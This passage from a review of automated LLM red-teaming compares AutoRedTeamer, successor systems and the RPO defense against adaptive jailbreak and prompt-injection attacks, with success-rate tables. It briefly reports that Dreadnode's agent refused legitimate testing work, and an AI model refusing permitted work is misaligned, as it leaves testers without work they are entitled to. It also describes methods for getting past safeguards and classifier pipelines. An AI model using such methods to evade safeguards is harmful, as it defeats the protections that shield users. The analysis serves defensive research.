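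The source of the 20% is less clear. AutoRedTeamer's ASR of 82% is 22 percentage points (37%) higher than that of PAIR and TAP, and 15 points (22%) higher than AutoDAN-Turbo's. The appendix has a difference of exactly 20 points, but between one fixed pair of attacks and the Pliny template. If the 20% refers to AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest of the four main competitors on Llama, the abstract's two numbers come from comparisons with different competitors, because AutoDAN-Turbo used fewer calls per request than AutoRedTeamer. The abstract of the NeurIPS version repeats both claims.

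### What the agent adds

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 69% to 43% without memory, and to 12% when the system picked attacks at random. Both versions did worse than PAIR, one of the attacks in the library, which reached 53% on its own. Random choice even did worse than the Pliny template (37%) and ArtPrompt (39%), so adding the wrong attack can apparently weaken a good one.

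The new attacks mattered less. On Llama, the system reached 75% with only the human-designed attacks, 78% with only the proposer's attacks and 82% with both. The text gives 86% for the full system, but the table beside it and the main results both give 82%. ArtPrompt's ASR on Llama also varies across the paper, from 32% to 40%. Given these inconsistencies and the small sample of 240 requests, the 7-point gain from adding the proposer's attacks is modest evidence that reading new papers helps. The 78% is more interesting because it shows that an agent can build a competitive library without starting from the human-designed attacks.

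Zhou and colleagues also ran each of the ten best attack combinations from the agent's memory unchanged on HarmBench. The Pliny template combined with ArtPrompt reached 83% on Llama, one percentage point more than the full adaptive system. On this model, choosing attacks separately for each request therefore gained nothing over using one good pair for all of them.

The agent had to find that pair, but a simple search could have found it too. The four original attacks allow only 12 ordered pairs, and trying each pair once on all 240 requests would take 2,880 attempts, compared with the roughly 3,360 calls AutoRedTeamer used for its own test. The search becomes harder as the library grows, since 12 attacks allow 132 pairs and longer sequences add many more. The best pair may also differ between models. The agent's choices probably mattered more on GPT-4o and Claude, where the full system did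 far better than the Pliny template, but the team tested the fixed pairs only on Llama.

### Testing whole categories of risk

In another experiment, the agent received only the names of 314 risk categories from the AIR taxonomy, which classifies AI risks based on government regulations and company policies. AIR-Bench is a set of human-curated test prompts for the same categories. Zhou and Li helped create both the taxonomy and AIR-Bench.

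AutoRedTeamer's test cases had a higher attack success rate than AIR-Bench's across 43 broader groups of categories. On Llama-3-8B, the overall success rate rose from 21% to 90%. The team excluded attacks that encode the text, so the final prompts were readable and reusable.

Much of this increase comes from differences in how the two tests work. AIR-Bench's prompts are fixed, while AutoRedTeamer refined its prompts against the target for up to 20 rounds and replaced those that kept failing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense only if both estimate the same kind of quantity. AIR-Bench's rate measures how often a model fails on prompts that people chose in advance, while AutoRedTeamer's measures how often an attacker gets through after many attempts. The 90% rate is a useful warning about persistent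 attackers, but the 69-point gap does not measure the weaknesses that AIR-Bench missed.

A higher ASR can accompany worse coverage. Suppose a category contains ten kinds of harm and a model is vulnerable to one of them. A fixed set with one prompt for each kind gives an ASR of 10%. A system that replaces every failed prompt with a variation on the successful one could reach 100% and still find only that one weakness.

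Zhou and colleagues examined prompt diversity by plotting the embeddings of successful prompts from three randomly chosen groups. AutoRedTeamer's prompts covered an area comparable to AIR-Bench's and were much more spread out than PAIR's. This suggests that the system did not just repeat one prompt, but embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording. A plot of successful prompts also doesn't show which harms the agent stopped testing.

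A more direct approach is to include coverage in the score. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave ASR 60% of the weight and split the rest equally among diversity, novelty, the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and the share of target models broken at least once. They also found a limit to growing a library. When their agent could only add new prompt templates and adjust settings, each new template made the attacks more novel for only one or two rounds, and diversity leveled off no matter how many the agent added.

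### Related systems and successors

AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer both keep a library of attacks, but AutoDAN-Turbo fills its library by learning from its own attempts, while AutoRedTeamer starts from the research literature. Liu and colleagues reported that AutoDAN-Turbo also benefited from human-designed strategies, which raised its attack success rate on a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 88.5% to 93.4%.

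Other researchers store what the attacker learns in a model's weights. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to explore strategies, dropping unpromising ones early. Like AutoRedTeamer, *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) drew on jailbreak papers, using GPT-4o to extract their main ideas, but it also trained a defender alongside the attacker. The attacker's ASR reached 73% on one hardened model after the first round, and the defender eventually reduced it to 7%. AutoRedTeamer has no defender, so the weaknesses it finds have to be fixed separately.

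Several systems from 2026 reuse experience in ways that resemble AutoRedTeamer's memories. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo et al., 2026) tests AI coding assistants and looks up attacks that succeeded on similar tasks. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) argues that a similar case may be misleading, and that a successful sequence does not reveal which attack made the difference. Its agent instead condenses its experience into a short, readable guide and credits each success to the last attack used. It keeps a change to the guide only if the new version does better on separate validation cases. Unlike AutoRedTeamer's 30% threshold, this tests whether a change improves the whole system. However, crediting only the last attack could undervalue one that works by preparing the way for another.

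AutoRISE and AgenticRed go further than AutoRedTeamer by letting a model rewrite the attacking system itself. In AutoRISE, a coding agent edits the program that generates attacks. Late in a test on GPT-4.1, it reached an average ASR of 79%, compared with 64% for a version limited to new templates and settings. AutoRedTeamer's proposer also writes attacks as code, so Gautam and colleagues are not quite right to classify it as a library of strategies described in words. But its process for selecting and combining attacks is fixed, so the broader contrast with these systems holds.

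In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 design several complete red teaming systems in each generation and keep the best. The resulting systems had attack success rates of 96% on Llama-2-7B, where AutoDAN-Turbo reached 36%, and 100% on GPT-5.1. AutoRISE's prompts succeeded only 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 12.2% on GPT-5.4.

These figures are weak evidence of which system is better, or of whether GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-5.1. AgenticRed's systems write new prompts for each request and can check them with the judge until one works. AutoRISE is tested on a fixed set of 200 prompts, and a success requires two of three judges to agree. AgenticRed's ASRs are near-perfect, but it scored only 0.58 out of 1 on Llama-2-7B under StrongREJECT, which grades how useful a harmful answer is.

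The largest of the new systems is mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's attacker against a group of defender models that learned at the same time. The attacker could test drafts on a defender before submitting its final attack. In early trials with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so the team added more defenders with different weaknesses. The team then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) instead applies the library approach to prompt injection, with a collection of strategies that grows as the agent attacks more models.

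### Disclosure and misuse

Zhou and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities they found to the model providers before publication. They acknowledged that people could misuse the system and that better red teaming tools might strengthen attacks faster than defenses can improve. Their paper includes the instructions for AutoRedTeamer's modules and the code for one of its attacks.

Reporting a vulnerability gives the provider a chance to fix it, but a system that keeps producing attacks can find other vulnerabilities after the fix. Providers also cannot update copies of open models that people have already downloaded. AutoRedTeamer is not expensive to run, and AutoRISE's two main runs cost $116 in total.

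A common defense of such tools is that the attacks are already public. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security company Dreadnode makes this argument in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes Dreadnode's agent, which turns a tester's plain-language goals into attack programs. One person used the agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with an ASR of 85%. Dheekonda said defenders need to probe their systems before real attackers do, but acknowledged that work that once required scripting skills had become easier for everyone. Dreadnode published harmful outputs from the test without first coordinating with Meta.

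The argument is weaker for AutoRedTeamer than for a tool that only runs existing attacks. AutoRedTeamer's proposer writes code for attacks described in papers and combines ideas into new attacks, which reduces the skill and time someone needs to use published research. Refusals by the models that run these agents offer some protection. Help Net Security reports that Dreadnode's agent sometimes refused legitimate testing work, so the company used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 for the Llama test. An attacker could also switch models, and AutoRedTeamer already used an open model for everything except writing code.

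## How RPO held up against stronger attackers, 2024 to 2026

In the conclusion of the RPO paper, Zhou and colleagues suggested that "text-based jailbreaking may be an easier problem to address" than attacks on image classifiers. They also warned that publishing RPO could lead others to develop attacks that break it. Their threat model assumed that an attacker could switch freely between jailbreaks until one worked. The paper tested RPO against much weaker attackers than this, and later tests came closer to the threat model.

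### JailTrickBench, 2024

Xu, Liu and Liu (2024), in *Bag of Tricks*, introduced JailTrickBench, a benchmark of seven attacks and six defenses, including RPO. It uses 50 requests from AdvBench and 100 from another set, MaliciousInstruct. Three of the attacks are new here. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter use trained models to write adversarial suffixes, and GPTFuzz mutates handwritten jailbreaks. With GPT-4 as the judge, these were the attack success rates on AdvBench without and with RPO:

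| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 14% → 20% | 2% → 0% |
| AmpleGCG | 18% → 0% | 50% → 10% |
| AdvPrompter | 44% → 0% | 20% → 2% |
| PAIR | 36% → 30% | 6% → 6% |
| TAP | 32% → 22% | 12% → 6% |
| GPTFuzz | 92% → 60% | 22% → 18% |
| AutoDAN | 92% → 58% | 32% → 54% |
| Average | 47% → 27% | 21% → 14% |

On both models, RPO's average was lower than that of the three defenses that retrained the model. It was most effective against the two attacks that use models trained to write suffixes. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which both start from handwritten jailbreaks, still succeeded on about 60% of requests to Vicuna. RPO was also weak against handwritten jailbreaks in its own paper.

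The AutoDAN result on Llama-2-7B is more worrying, because RPO made the attack more successful. The same thing happened on MaliciousInstruct, where AutoDAN's success rate rose from 19% to 59%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The RPO paper could hardly have revealed this problem, because in its HarmBench results AutoDAN never succeeded on Llama-2-7B, with or without the suffix.

RPO, which finds its suffix by gradient search, also had no consistent advantage over simpler defenses. Self-Reminder, a handwritten instruction to behave responsibly that goes before and after the user's prompt, held the average on Llama-2-7B to 3%, while RPO held it to 14%. RPO did better on Vicuna, averaging 27% to Self-Reminder's 33%. SmoothLLM averaged about 10% on each model. Xu and colleagues first released their study in June 2024, five months before RPO's final version, so they may have tested an earlier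 suffix.

Attack success rates in JailTrickBench can also depend heavily on how answers are judged. Xu and colleagues used both GPT-4 and a phrase check, which counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. AmpleGCG's success rate against Vicuna with RPO was 100% by the phrase check and 0% when GPT-4 was the judge. An answer can avoid every phrase on the list and still be irrelevant or harmless, so the GPT-4 figures are more informative.

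### AutoRedTeamer against three defenses, 2025

Zhou and colleagues tested AutoRedTeamer and three single attacks against RPO, few-shot refusals and SmoothLLM. The target was Llama-3.1-70B, a newer and much larger model than the one on which the team had originally computed RPO's suffix. The success rates on HarmBench were:

| Attack | No defense | RPO | Few-shot refusals | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
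| PAIR | 60% | 7% | 36% | 48% |
| ArtPrompt | 39% | 12% | 16% | 32% |
| Few-shot attack | 42% | 5% | 27% | 29% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 39% | 54% | 74% |

RPO was the strongest of the three defenses against every attack. It also reduced PAIR's success rate far more than it had in JailTrickBench, which suggests that how well RPO works depends heavily on the model and setup. Andy Zhou and Bo Li worked on both systems, so this was not an independent test.

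RPO held up less well against AutoRedTeamer (last row), preventing only 52% of its successes compared with 88% of PAIR's. The three single attacks broke 7%, 12% and 5% of requests against RPO, so trying all three would have broken at most 24%. AutoRedTeamer broke 39%, so the rest must have come from combinations of attacks or from other attacks in its library. Low success rates for individual attacks can therefore understate the risk from someone who can choose among them.

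AutoRedTeamer's general methods got past the RPO suffix on more than a third of requests, although the system was not built to defeat RPO in particular.

### The Attacker Moves Second

A much stronger test came in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted their methods to each defense and used a large computing budget. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The paper's 14 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

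The team tested RPO against two attacks, both using requests from HarmBench. One trained a language model through reinforcement learning to find prompts that got past the defense, and it reached an ASR of 98%. The other, a version of GCG, reached 96%, although RPO had stopped GCG completely in its own JailbreakBench test.

The 2025 preprint does not name the base model behind RPO in this test or give its ASR without the suffix, so it is impossible to calculate how much protection RPO provided. But the base model alone probably does not explain the result. In the RPO paper's HarmBench test, GCG succeeded on 65.6% of requests to undefended Vicuna, the weakest of the four models. Nasr and colleagues had a higher success rate even with RPO in place.

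They also tested two other prompt-level defenses, designed to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On some models, an automated search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 14 queries with either defense, compared with 13 with none. Nasr and colleagues concluded that these prompts add no robustness, although Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%.

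Defenses that change a model's weights did no better. Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to resist harmful requests, had a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench. So the fact that RPO is a prompt does not by itself explain why it failed.

These results also suggest why text had looked easier to defend than images. In vision, weak defenses soon fail because algorithms that need little compute reliably break them. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and often worse than skilled people. Participants in their red teaming contest collectively broke all 29 prompt injection scenarios, while the automated search broke 69%. A text defense can survive the standard automated attacks because they are weak. The contest did not include RPO.

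### Why the success rates differ so much

RPO's best-known result is an ASR of 6%, AutoRedTeamer's is 39% and the highest in the adaptive tests is 98%. They come from quite different experiments:

| | RPO paper | AutoRedTeamer | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with RPO | 6% | 39% | 98% |
| ASR without RPO | 50% | 82% | Not reported |
| Target model | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-70B | Not named |
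| Requests | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | HarmBench |
| Attacker | Ready-made PAIR prompts | Agent choosing from a library | Model trained against the defense |
| Judge | Llama Guard | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier and manual checks |

The number of attempts alone can have a large effect. The trained attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, or 160 in total. If the attempts were independent and one success was enough, a success rate of just 2.4% per attempt would produce an overall rate of 98%:

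$$1 - (1 - 0.024)^{160} \approx 0.98$$

The real attempts were not independent, because the attacker learned from earlier ones. It also had information an ordinary user would lack, including the methods section of the RPO paper and the probability the target model assigned to a harmful answer. The 98% thus measures whether a determined, well-informed attacker can eventually succeed, and the 6% how often prompts written without RPO in mind still work after an operator adds it.

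The evaluations also used different judges. Llama Guard misses many harmful answers, which could make RPO look better than it is. Part of the trained attacker's reward came from HarmBench's classifier, so the attacker could have learned to fool the classifier without obtaining harmful answers, which would make RPO look worse than it is. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

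### Did RPO train against too few attacks?

Nasr and colleagues argue that retraining a model on fixed or weak attacks does not generalize. They write that in vision, only training that keeps optimizing new attacks has produced meaningful robustness. RPO already does something similar, because its search regenerates GCG and PAIR attacks against the current suffix.

RPO optimizes its suffix over only about ten rounds of attacks, and between rounds it can adjust the suffix to counter attacks that the suffix no longer stops. Zhou and colleagues estimated that computing an RPO suffix takes only about an eighth as much computation as computing a GCG attack suffix. The defense had therefore received far less optimization than a determined attacker could apply.

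RPO's search used only three attacks, none of which involved an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. That could explain the 98% result, but not the 96% result, because GCG was one of the three. The small budget is a more plausible cause of the GCG result, along with possible differences in the base model.

More frequent updates may not be enough, since Prompt Adversarial Tuning keeps updating its attack during training and still became less effective against an adaptive version of GCG. A short string may also be too limited to stop every attack, whereas adversarial training can adjust all of a model's weights. It would help distinguish between these explanations to recompute RPO's suffix with more kinds of attack and a larger budget, then repeat the adaptive tests on the same base model.

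### The case for a cheap defense

Many people who try to jailbreak a model copy a known prompt or run a standard tool, and a defense can be useful against them even if an expert can break it. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument for detectors, separate models that flag suspicious text, and call them a useful but limited part of a broader defense. RPO could reasonably serve the same role. It takes little compute to run, and on Llama-3.1-70B it stopped most of the PAIR attacks that succeeded without it.

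Prompt-level defenses can also be less disruptive than detectors. In the prompt injection tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defense. It completed only 39% with either of two detectors, Protect AI and PIGuard, but 75% with Spotlighting and 73% with Prompt Sandwiching, which are both prompt-level defenses. This comparison did not include RPO.

The argument depends on the suffix helping the model it is added to. JailTrickBench's AutoDAN results show that the suffix can make a model easier to jailbreak, so an operator would need to test it on the deployed model, including with attacks that were not used to compute it. The RPO paper acknowledges that the suffix usually does not provide full robustness and recommends research on combining several defenses.

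### Later baselines and successors

Researchers now often use RPO as a baseline when testing new defenses, including defenses for diffusion language models. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many at once, using the text on both sides. In *The Devil behind the mask*, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can exploit this way of filling gaps, and used RPO's published suffix as one of two defenses in their experiments. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares its detection method with RPO, Self-Reminder and DiffuGuard, a defense that changes how a diffusion model generates its answer. The paper uses RPO as a fixed suffix, without tuning it to the test attacks.

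RPO would probably transfer poorly to these models. Its search optimizes a suffix to make the answer begin with a refusal, but an attacker can supply parts of the answer and let a diffusion model fill in the rest. Results for Self-Reminder support this concern. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) found that an attack of this general type still succeeded on about 70% of HarmBench requests with the reminder in place. On JailbreakBench, the reminder made the attack more successful on all three models tested.

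A reminder can still help as part of a larger defense. *DiffuGuard* (2025) reports that its method alone reduced the average ASR across a range of attacks from 47.9% to 27.8%. Combined with Self-Reminder, it reduced the ASR of two attacks designed for diffusion models from 96.8% to 27.9%.

For conventional models, some work has tried to make defensive prompts easier to read. RPO's suffix looks like random text, and Zhou and colleagues left meaningful suffixes to future work. In 2024, Chen Xiong, Xiangyu Qi and two colleagues introduced Defensive Prompt Patch, which searches for an interpretable suffix while trying to preserve useful answers. Operators can inspect a readable prompt more easily, but the results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching suggest that readability provides little protection against an adaptive attacker.

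### Safeguards in deployed systems

Developers of leading models now rely on several layers of protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have used safeguard pipelines around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, with classifiers that can check both user input and model output. Training a model on automated attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, adds another layer. These layers remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. An open-source pipeline that researchers built with input and output classifiers reduced the ASR to 0% on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. A black-box attack designed to get through the pipeline in stages then reached 71% on the same set.
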